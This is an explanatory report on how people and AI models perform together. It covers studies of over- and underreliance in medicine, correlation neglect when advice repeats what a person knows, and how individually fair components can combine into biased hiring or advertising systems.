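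The accuracy gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b was smaller when people used the models, because users both introduced mistakes and corrected them. GPT-4o was more accurate alone than with users on most questions, and users did better than the model on only 15 percent. Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker model, made more mistakes for users to catch, and its users did better than the model alone on 44 percent of questions and worse on 39 percent.

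Users' accuracy on individual questions was even harder to predict than their average accuracy. Its correlation with the model's accuracy when it answered alone was about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the conversations had made no difference. Adding people's accuracy without the model to the prediction raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

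Only 34 percent of the conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user asking the original question nearly word for word and submitting the model's answer. Many users asked a related question instead, often leaving out a number or condition needed to solve the problem. Users in the medical conversations also left out needed information, but these users did so even with the complete question on the screen.

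Chang and colleagues also tried to make joint testing cheaper by training a simulated user on the real conversations. Before training, it made too few human mistakes, much like the simulated patients, and its results correlated at about 0.4 with those of real users on new questions. Training raised the correlation to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b, but letting Llama-3.1-8b answer alone in its own words already gave 0.61. The simulator learned from people using the same two models on similar questions, so it might do worse with a new model or task.

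### Doctors who check a model's answers

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though doctors should be better than the public at recognising a good medical answer. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

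*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual decisions and shows why a person and a model together can do worse than the model alone. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions, first on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician did worse with CORA than alone.

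The published counts make it possible to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at first:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA alone was right 644 times (87.5 percent), and the physicians' final answers were right 608 times. The physicians did better with CORA than on their own but worse than CORA alone, a result called augmentation without synergy. Perfect selection between their initial answers and CORA's would have produced 692 correct decisions. The physicians lost 61 of these by not adopting CORA's correct answer (underreliance), 17 by giving up their own correct answer when CORA was wrong (overreliance), and 6 by abandoning a correct answer that CORA shared. Their gain was about half of what perfect selection would have added, compared with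 21 to 38 percent in an earlier experiment by Riedl and Weidmann.

Chanda and colleagues are concerned with the effect of citations and emphasise overreliance, although physicians missed more than three times as many correct answers through underreliance. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, and in only 2 of 25 if they did not. But apparent support also helped them accept good advice, as they adopted CORA's correct answer in 93 of 121 cases with such support and in 17 of 50 without it.

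These differences do not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already convinced by an answer may have judged its sources more generously. A trial that randomly showed or hid the citations could distinguish between these explanations. The order of the steps may also have mattered, since people can be reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time.

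Rates of overreliance from different studies are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The 17 harmful changes in the CORA study are 2 percent of all decisions, 18 percent of CORA's errors, and 35 percent of the errors in cases that the physician had first answered correctly. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in 5,264 assisted readings. Those cases are 0.2 percent of all the readings but 10 percent of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. The overall rate is low mostly because the model was accurate, so it would not reliably predict how the same pathologists would do with a model that made more mistakes.

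Time pressure could make overreliance worse, though the evidence is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists' use of AI advice, automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though the experiment may have had too few such cases to detect a change. It did seem to move the pathologists' answers further towards the AI's mistakes.

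### Wrong advice on purpose

When a model is usually right, researchers may wait a long time to see how people respond to its mistakes, so they can plant wrong advice instead. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a deliberately biased AI. The AI's advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

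Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past patients with the help of three AI tools, according to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025). Good performance meant showing high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The researchers' article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

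A decline of more than 100 percent is possible because the researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergency patients from the rest. Suppose that, without AI, participants rated emergency patients 30 points more worrying than the others. The best predictions would widen that gap to between 46 and 50 points. The most misleading would shrink it to about 1 point or reverse it, with emergency patients rated up to 6 points less worrying than the others.

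These figures describe the two extremes, and a hospital would also need to know how often each occurs. If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, with effects in the middle of the reported ranges, the help would outweigh the harm once about 64 percent of the predictions were good. Most hospitals would demand a much more accurate model than that. But this average gives a missed emergency the same weight as an unnecessary alarm, and it does not show whether nurses would catch the model's worst mistakes. The participants in this experiment mostly did not, but nearly all of them were students, and experienced nurses might have resisted the bad predictions better.

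### Failures of the model, of communication and of judgement

A wrong final answer can have different causes, which need different remedies. The model fails if it can't solve the problem even with full information. Communication fails if the model can solve the problem but never gives the right answer in the actual conversation. Judgement fails if the person doesn't use a right answer the model gave, or gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.

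When people used the three models to name medical conditions, the smallest share of failures came from cases the models got wrong even on their own, about 5 in every 100. In conversation, the models failed to mention a relevant condition in another 26. In at least 34 more, the model mentioned one but the user left it out of their final answer. Even a model with perfect medical knowledge could have prevented only the first 5 failures if people had used it in the same way. A more knowledgeable model could make a larger difference in choosing the right care, where the models alone were wrong in 44 cases out of 100.

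ChatBench shows a similar split between errors of communication and errors of judgement. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, got the question right every time. GPT-4o gave the user the correct answer in only 36 percent of those conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, usually after the user changed the question. In the CORA study, the system and the physicians worked from the same written question, so nobody could leave out a symptom. Of the 128 wrong final answers, 67 came after CORA had given the correct one, which makes them failures of judgement. In the other 61, CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician had started with the right answer.

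Whether a failure counts as the model's or as one of communication depends partly on what one expects a model to do. If a patient forgets to mention where the pain is, a good doctor asks, so a model that doesn't ask could count as the part that failed. *SymptomAI* (2026) studied this by randomly assigning people with real symptoms to five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini, ranging from a structured medical interview to an open conversation. Because all five used the same underlying model, a difference in accuracy would come from how they gathered information. Without recruiting anyone, an evaluator could give a model the incomplete first messages from Bean and colleagues' published conversations and check whether it asks for what is missing. Testing whether people answer those questions and then choose the right suggestion still requires human participants.

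## Can a more accurate component make the whole system less accurate?

It can, because a group's accuracy depends on which cases its members get wrong as well as how many. Daoust's *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (2022) shows this with the puzzle of the "Erratic Juror", who is wrong more often than right but still makes the jury more reliable.

Five jurors decide a series of cases by majority vote. Ordinary problems make up 65 percent of the cases, and unusual ones, which Daoust calls specialty problems, make up the other 35 percent. A regular juror is right on 99 percent of the ordinary problems but only half of the specialty problems. An erratic juror is right on 10 percent of the ordinary problems and 90 percent of the specialty problems. Overall, a regular juror is right about 82 percent of the time and an erratic juror 38 percent.

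| Erratic jurors out of five | Average juror | Jury on ordinary problems | Jury on specialty problems | Jury on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.9% | 65.0% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 97.6% | 80.0% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 55.5% | 26.6% | 91.8% | 49.4% |

Five regular jurors voting together are hardly more accurate than one, because on specialty problems each is right only half the time, and so is their majority. Replacing two of them with erratic jurors raises the jury's accuracy from 82.5 to 91.4 percent, even though the average juror is now much less accurate. The erratic jurors often swing the vote to the right answer on specialty problems, and the three regular jurors outvote them on ordinary ones. If one of the erratic jurors then learns the regular jurors' methods, that juror's accuracy rises from 38 to 82 percent, but the jury's falls from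 91.4 to 87.7 percent.

One more erratic juror can reverse this benefit. A third gives the erratic jurors a majority, and the jury then gets most ordinary problems wrong. In another of Daoust's examples, with 15 jurors and less reliable regular jurors, one erratic juror raises the jury's reliability only from 80.3 to 80.7 percent, and a second lowers it to 79.7 percent.

Daoust assumes that jurors vote without discussion, that every vote counts equally and that errors are independent within each kind of problem. Among specialty problems, for instance, one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a juror who became better at both kinds of problem could only help the jury. The erratic juror who adopts regular methods gains 89 points on ordinary problems, where the jury hardly needed help, but loses 40 points on specialty problems, where the jury needed it.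 The juror's average score does not show this loss because it combines both kinds of problem.

Daoust also considers a juror who knows both methods and uses whichever suits the problem. This would improve both the juror's accuracy and the jury's, but only if the juror can tell which kind of problem it is. An organisation that wants to send each case to the person or model that handles it best must also be able to tell which kind of case it is. The arithmetic is the same for people and AI models, so a company could also lose accuracy by replacing an eccentric model with one that is better on average but fails on the same cases as the others.

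### Two estimates with related errors

A person who receives advice from an AI can give the better source more weight, which a simple vote does not allow. But the right weights depend on how the two sources' errors are related. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the price of a house, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The variance of their errors (the average squared error) is 1 for the person and 0.25 for the AI. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the variance, which gives 0.8 for the AI and 0.2 for the person.

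Now let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the AI and 1 for the person, so the variance of the joint estimate is:

0.8² × 0.25 + 0.2² × 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × r × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 + 0.16r

With independent errors, the joint variance is 0.2, which is better than the AI's 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when r is 0.3125, and above that the pair does worse than the AI alone. Someone who knew r could choose better weights:

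| Correlation r | Joint variance with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Best weights (AI, person) | Joint variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.3125 | 0.250 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.241 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 1.33, −0.33 | 0.200 |

A person who knew r would never do worse than the AI, because they could always give the AI's estimate a weight of 1 and their own a weight of 0, and would use other weights only if those did better. When the correlation is very high, the person's estimate becomes useful again. At r = 0.8, the person tends to err in the same direction as the AI but by more, so when the person's estimate is higher than the AI's, the AI's is probably too high as well. The best joint estimate is then lower than both.

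The person's and the AI's errors can be correlated because both rely on some of the same evidence. Suppose the AI averages four independent measurements, each with an error variance of 1, and the person has one such measurement. If the person's measurement is new, weighting the AI's estimate by 0.8 and the person's by 0.2 counts all five measurements equally, and the joint variance is 0.2. If the person's measurement is one of the AI's four, the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, and the same weights count that measurement twice. It gets a weight of 0.4 while the other three get 0.2 each, which raises the joint variance to 0.28. The AI's estimate alone has a variance of 0.25, so the person would have done better to accept it unchanged. Treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

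### When advice repeats what the person knows

Correlation neglect can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1 percent of those who do not. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if both always react to the same shadow on the same scan, they flag exactly the same patients, and the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent evidence could then start treating someone who very likely does not have the disease.

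Amin and colleagues show that the improvement from AI advice over the person alone equals the value the AI's new information would have if used perfectly, minus the loss from using it imperfectly. That value is never negative, because a perfect user can ignore the advice. AI assistance therefore makes a person less accurate only when the loss from imperfect use is larger than the value of the information. The proof covers common measures of error such as squared error.

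They then apply this to numerical estimates. The person and the AI each draw on some of the same pool of clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The quality of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. Write τ₀ for the precision of what the person would assume before seeing any evidence, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's. If the person ignores the overlap, the average squared error of the joint estimate is:

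1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the person would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. When λ is below one half, advice from even a weak AI improves the person's estimates. When λ is above one half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). For example, if τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and λ is 0.67, an AI with a precision below 0.68 makes the person's estimates worse. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the two together do better than either alone, and above that the AI alone does best. If λ is above 0.75, the pair can't do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, whatever the AI's precision.

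### A model of yes-or-no decisions

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the analysis to yes-or-no decisions and allow people to give the AI too much or too little weight. Each side's evidence produces a score that is positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no", and further from zero when the evidence is stronger. The person adds the two scores, with weights, and answers according to the sign of the total. Four quantities determine how accurate the answer is:

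- Capability (τ_H for the person, τ_A for the AI) measures how informative each side's evidence is. Someone with capability τ who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A capability of 1 gives 76 percent.
- Overlap (λ) is again the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- Awareness (α) is the fraction of this overlap that the person takes into account. It is 1 for someone who sees the overlap correctly and 0 for someone who ignores it.
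- Trust (β) multiplies the weight that the person gives the AI's evidence. A value of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and lower values mean that the person discounts the AI.

When awareness is 0, the person simply adds their own score to β times the AI's. Kong and colleagues prove that the pair is then right with probability:

Φ[(τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A))]

Comparing this with the accuracy of the person and the AI alone gives three regions:

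| Region | Who is most accurate | Where it occurs if the person ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment | The person alone | λ is above 1 − β/2, and τ_A is below τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β |
| Complementarity (synergy) | The two together | τ_A is between the limits for the other two regions |
| Automation | The AI alone | τ_A is above τ_H[2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)]/(4βλ) |

As the overlap grows, the complementarity region shrinks from both sides, and at complete overlap it disappears. Some numbers show how a better AI can lower accuracy. Take a person who is right 76.0 percent of the time alone, an AI that shares 90 percent of its evidence with that person, and no awareness of the overlap:

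| Accuracy of the AI alone | Pair, if the person gives the AI full weight (β = 1) | Pair, if the person gives it half weight (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 65.1% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | 76.7% |

When the AI improves from 58.8 to 65.1 percent, the pair becomes slightly less accurate, because the AI supplies more evidence that the person double counts and little that is new. The table also shows that underreliance can partly offset correlation neglect. Giving the AI half weight instead of full weight means the person counts the shared evidence one and a half times rather than twice, which is a smaller error. Once the AI is more accurate than the person, full weight does better because discounting the AI wastes too much good evidence. Persuading staff to trust an AI more could therefore make them less accurate if the AI is weak and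 mostly repeats what they know.

These losses are small. With full weight, ignoring the overlap never makes the pair more than about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone. If the person gives the AI twice its proper weight, the loss compared with working alone can reach about 3.5 points.

Replacing a model can cause a larger loss than that. Suppose a person works with an AI that is right 69 percent of the time, and only 10 percent of its evidence overlaps with the person's. Together they are right 79.9 percent of the time. The company then switches to an AI that is right 76 percent of the time but has a 90 percent overlap, and the pair's accuracy falls to 76.6 percent. Knowing the exact overlap would not help, because the person and the new AI are equally capable and the person already gives them equal weight, which is optimal. Perfect use of advice ensures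 that the pair does at least as well as either partner alone, but it cannot replace the independent evidence that the old model supplied. Choosing between the two models by their own accuracy would therefore lead the company to pick the one that makes the pair less accurate.

Both papers therefore recommend training AI to predict what people miss. Kong and colleagues also suggest withholding advice in the impairment region and letting the AI decide alone in the automation region. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes an interface that could also help. When a radiologist is likely to mistake the AI's agreement for confirmation, it would show the AI's uncertainty and suggest looking for other information.

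### What the ChatBench data show

Kong and colleagues estimated their model from ChatBench, the multiple-choice experiment with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. They used 2,199 answers from 315 people who had tried each question alone before consulting the AI. They measured the strength of a person's evidence by the person's stated confidence, and the strength of the AI's evidence by its success rate over about 50 attempts at the same question.

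| | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Across both models, users' accuracy rose from 61.2 percent alone to 82.4 percent with AI. GPT-4o falls in the automation region because it was significantly more accurate alone than with users. Llama-3.1-8b is on the boundary between complementarity and automation because its accuracy alone and with users differed by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Kong and colleagues assigned these regions by comparing the measured accuracies, so the results do not test whether the formulas place the boundaries correctly.

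The estimated trust was 0.285, which means that people gave the AI's evidence only a little more than a quarter of the weight a rational person would. The estimate stayed between 0.22 and 0.37 under different ways of handling questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong. But users had to judge how reliable an answer was from one conversation, without seeing the AI's success rate over 50 attempts. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore be a lack of information.

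Kong and colleagues simulated better-calibrated trust with a rule for cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in 92 percent of disagreements, compared with 70 percent for real users, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7 percent. That is still slightly below GPT-4o alone, so most of the gain came from letting the AI decide. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than real users. Users could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which apparently helped more than the statistics did when the model often made mistakes.

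The data say much less about double counting. One method of estimation put awareness at 0.315 and another at 1, the highest possible value. The methods also disagreed about the overlap:

| | Overlap with GPT-4o | Overlap with Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from how people weighted the AI | 0.478 | 0.365 |
| Calculated from which questions people and the AI found hard | 0.071 | 0.127 |

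Kong and colleagues prefer the estimates based on the questions because they measure overlap more directly. The 0.478 for GPT-4o is also higher than their model allows, given the capabilities they estimated. By the preferred method, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. With either method, Kong and colleagues can reject the hypothesis that people ignored the overlap completely, but the overlap was so small that double counting could not have reduced accuracy much. ChatBench is therefore much better evidence of underreliance than of correlation neglect.

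One result supports testing models alone, because it suggests that people treat different models alike. Kong and colleagues sorted the answers by whether the person and the AI had each been right, and detected no difference in how users of the two models reached their final answers. The gain from AI was 8 points larger with GPT-4o, and about 93 percent of that difference came from which questions each AI got right, with a confidence interval from 68 to 148 percent. But this comparison covers only two models, one interface and one type of question. It also leaves out the 685 answers, almost a quarter, in which the AI never committed to one option, so it misses many of the communication failures that made real conversations hard to predict.

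### Radiologists who count the same X-ray twice

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives stronger evidence of double counting. All the radiologists saw the patient's chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the case. This let the researchers compare what each radiologist believed before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

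The clinical history improved diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The history gave the radiologists useful information that the AI, trained only on images, lacked. But both also relied on the same X-ray, so their errors could easily be related. The researchers compared several descriptions of how radiologists combined the evidence. In the one that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading.

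Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would still improve their diagnoses, though by less than they could. Ignoring the dependence between the two readings, however, can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without AI. This fits the experiment's results, in which the predictions helped uncertain radiologists and harmed confident ones. But the results don't establish how the radiologists reasoned, and the researchers leave open the possibility that they reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

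Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each case, taking into account accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. For most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist without AI or the AI alone. Radiologists with AI would have been the best choice for many more cases if they had combined the information correctly. The accuracy of the AI and of the radiologists was the same in both calculations, so the best way to organise the work depended on how radiologists used the advice.

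### What simple models leave out

In both 2026 models, the AI passes on all of its evidence and the person knows how capable each side is. Real users often fail to get a correct answer from an AI that could have given one, as in the medical conversations in the previous section. The models also give each person fixed habits, but a real user might accept a chatbot's arithmetic and question its moral advice. An average trust of 0.285 could therefore describe someone who relies heavily on the AI for some questions and ignores it for others.

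Overlap may also change as AI improves. In ChatBench, the preferred estimates of overlap differed significantly between the two AIs. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should remain roughly constant if each new model uses more clues drawn at random from the same pool. But training a model to imitate radiologists' reports could raise both its accuracy and its overlap with radiologists. Language models can also share errors with one another, which matters when one model checks another's work.

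The calculations for yes-or-no decisions assume that both answers are equally common. Kong and colleagues show that when one answer is more common, as in screening for a rare disease, every combination that was in the impairment or automation region stays there, and other combinations may fall there too. The calculations also treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

In both models, if the AI keeps improving and people keep ignoring any overlap, the AI alone eventually outperforms the pair. Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" under these conditions. Learning could change this prediction most, because a person who accounted for the overlap correctly would always do at least as well as the AI alone. Amin and colleagues suggest extending their model to repeated decisions, in which people could gradually learn when the AI gives them new information.

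## Can fair components make a biased system?

Combining components can change fairness as well as accuracy. An employer could use a résumé filter and an interview panel that each pass a fairness test, and still hire one group far less often than another. Whether that counts as unfair depends on the definition, and researchers mostly use one of two:

- Individual fairness requires that similar people have similar chances. For each task, someone first has to decide how different any two people, u and v, are on a scale D from 0 to 1. If p_u and p_v are their chances of selection, a fair procedure keeps |p_u − p_v| no larger than D(u, v). Two equally qualified applicants have a D of 0, so they must have the same chance of an interview.
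- Group fairness requires that groups have equal rates on average. Some tests compare the share of each group that an employer selects. Others compare error rates, such as the share of qualified people whom the employer rejects.

### Two fair advertisers and one slot

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved that individually fair components can form an unfair system. In its main example, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for the only ad slot on a web page. Suppose two visitors, Ana and Ben, are equally qualified for the job, but Ana is much more likely to buy household goods.

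1. The household advertiser bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2. This is fair for its own task, because the two differ in how likely they are to buy.
2. The job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5, which is fair because they are equally qualified.
3. When both advertisers bid, the household advertiser offers more and wins.
4. Ana sees the job advertisement only if the household advertiser stays out and the job advertiser bids, so her chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Ben's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

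Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see the job, although neither advertiser broke its own rule. If the job advertiser bids for both with probability q, their chances differ by (p_v − p_u)q, where p_u and p_v are now the household advertiser's probabilities. The difference disappears only if the household advertiser treats the two alike or the job advertiser never bids. Dwork and Ilvento show that whatever rule decides who wins a contested slot, some pair of fair advertisers produces an unfair result.

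They also give a remedy that leaves both advertisers unchanged. The page first picks one advertiser at random, and only that advertiser decides whether to bid. If the two are equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement 25 percent of the time. But the page shows fewer advertisements overall, and Ana now sees one 65 percent of the time instead of 90 percent.

Checking group averages can miss this kind of unfairness. Suppose the household advertiser bids heavily for new mothers, and the job advertiser notices that its advertisement reaches too few women. The job advertiser could bid more for women in general until it reaches men and women equally often. But the extra advertisements would go mostly to women without young children, and new mothers would still rarely see them. The job advertiser may not know who has children, because the law may forbid it to collect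 that information.

A system can also fail a test based on group averages while passing a test of individual fairness. Suppose a lender approves each person in group B with probability 0.75. In group A, half the people each have a 0.5 probability of approval, and the other half are always approved. Both groups have an approval rate of 75 percent. If everyone applies twice, with independent decisions, and needs only one approval, the rates become 93.75 percent for group B and 87.5 percent for group A. Yet no two people's chances of approval are further apart than before, and many are closer. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as a technicality, because the lender could avoid it only by ignoring real differences within group A.

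### Hiring in stages

In a pipeline, people can drop out at each stage, and only those who remain reach the next one. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs at a company:

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get an interview | 400 (40%) | 340 (34%) | 85% |
| Interviewees who get a job | 100 (25%) | 72 (21.2%) | 85% |
| Applicants who get a job | 100 (10%) | 72 (7.2%) | 72% |

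The four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting employment discrimination, treats it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. If a group's selection rate is 85 percent of the highest group's at each of two stages, each stage meets this standard, but the whole process fails it, because 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. A third stage with the same shortfall would bring the ratio down to about 61 percent.

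Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) worked out in *Fair Pipelines* when fairness multiplies in this way for qualified applicants. A qualified person's chance of being hired equals their chance of getting an interview times their chance of being hired once interviewed. The ratios between the groups' chances therefore multiply, provided that fairness at both stages is measured among people who are qualified for the job itself.

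A company might easily measure the first stage differently, by whether it treats equally strong résumés alike. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job well, but only 50 in group B have a strong résumé, compared with 80 in group A, because fewer had help writing one. The filter passes every strong résumé, and the panel then hires half of the qualified people it meets from each group. Group A gets 40 jobs and group B gets 25, or 62.5 percent as many, although each stage is fair by its own standard. Bower and colleagues note that this problem is more likely when different organisations run the two stages with different goals.

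Stages that look unfair can also cancel each other out. In one of Bower and colleagues' examples, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for a job, and the same share of each group is qualified. The company interviews 15 from the majority and 5 from the minority, so minority applicants are three times as likely to be interviewed. It then hires majority interviewees at three times the minority's rate. On average, it hires 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, or 2 percent of each group. Dwork and Ilvento likewise found that careful combinations of seemingly unfair components can be fair. But a later stage cannot always correct an earlier one. If only one minority applicant reaches the interview, the company can hire at most one person from the minority.

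Individual fairness is harder to preserve when a later stage compares people with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that forms a team and later promotes its best performer. Similar people may have the same chance of joining a team, and each manager may judge the team's members fairly. But if the company nearly always pairs minority employees with a more qualified colleague, those employees will rarely be promoted. The company might do this out of malice or to give each of them a mentor. An auditor who checked only the selection and the managers' judgements would find nothing wrong. Dwork and colleagues prove that even two fair stages can together treat similar people arbitrarily differently.

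One solution is to group teams by the features that could affect the managers' later decision, then give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team. Whoever designs the first stage then needs to know the range of rules the managers might use, but not the exact rule.

Dwork and colleagues accept that testing the pipeline as a whole would catch much of this unfairness, but it would not show the company how to design any one stage. It could also miss differences that averages hide. Suppose one new employee has a 70 percent chance of promotion. An equally qualified employee has a 70 percent chance of joining a team where promotion is certain and a 30 percent chance of joining one where it is impossible. Their overall chances are equal, but only the second employee knows the result on the first day.

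### A fair score and the person who uses it

In many pipelines, a person makes the final decision. Suppose a risk score flags 30 percent of group A and the same share of group B for investigation. An official acts on 60 percent of the flags for group A and 90 percent of those for group B, and so investigates 18 percent of group A and 27 percent of group B. The score passes a test of equal flag rates, yet members of group B are one and a half times as likely to be investigated. Such a difference could matter greatly in bail or child-welfare cases.

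These rates alone do not prove the official is prejudiced, because the official may have had good reasons to dismiss more of group A's flags. But people may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* discusses how this could affect hiring, where a recruiter may look for information that confirms a first opinion of an applicant.

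Even without prejudice, a gain in joint accuracy may not reach everyone. In the example from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* where a person with a loss of 0.75 and an algorithm with a loss of 0.5 reach 0.45 together, the averages combine two equally large groups:

| Loss | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
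| Gap between groups | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The pair almost closes the gap, but group 2 is better off with the person alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever there is synergy, at least one group fails to gain compared with the person alone. They assume that the joint loss for each group lies between the person's loss and the algorithm's. If every group gained, the algorithm would have to be better than the person for every group. The joint loss could then never fall below the algorithm's, so there would be no synergy. The group that fails to gain may simply have the same loss as before. The assumption may not hold when a person and a chatbot reach an answer that neither had at the start.

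The gap can also grow. In another example from Donahue and colleagues, with three groups, the largest gap is 0.80 for the person alone and 0.83 for the algorithm alone, but 0.845 for the two together, even though they achieve synergy. The researchers also show that the joint gap cannot exceed the larger of the two separate gaps if the person does at least as well as the algorithm on either the group with the highest joint loss or the group with the lowest, and the algorithm does at least as well as the person on the other.

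### When hiding gender backfires

A common way to prevent discrimination is to hide gender or race from the model. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that this can backfire when a biased person makes the final decision. Suppose men and women with otherwise similar backgrounds differ by 2 points on average on a test, but a recruiter believes the gap is 10. A model that ignores gender predicts one average score for both. The recruiter learns how well people do in general but nothing about the gap, so continues to assume 10 points. A model that includes gender gives the recruiter a reason to revise that belief.

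In their basic model, the recruiter's new gap is (1 − w)δ + wΔ, where δ is the gap the recruiter believed in before, Δ is the true gap, and w is the weight the recruiter gives the data. This weight grows with the amount of data. If δ is 10 points, Δ is 2 points and w is 0.75, the gap falls to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points.

| Average gap in the final estimates | Model ignores gender | Model includes gender |
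|---|---|---|
| The company uses the prediction directly | 0 | 2 |
| The recruiter combines it with prior beliefs | 10 | 4 |

An auditor who looked only at the model would prefer the version without gender, even though it leads to a larger gap in the recruiter's estimates. This result depends on the recruiter overestimating the gap and being willing to learn from the data. An unbiased recruiter would not need the correction. Gillis and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be other reasons to keep such information out of a model.

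They also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how others had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. Some averages combined men and women, and others were separate for each. The women had done slightly better overall. Participants guessed that women had done worse when they saw combined averages, but their guesses for men and women were about the same when they saw separate ones.

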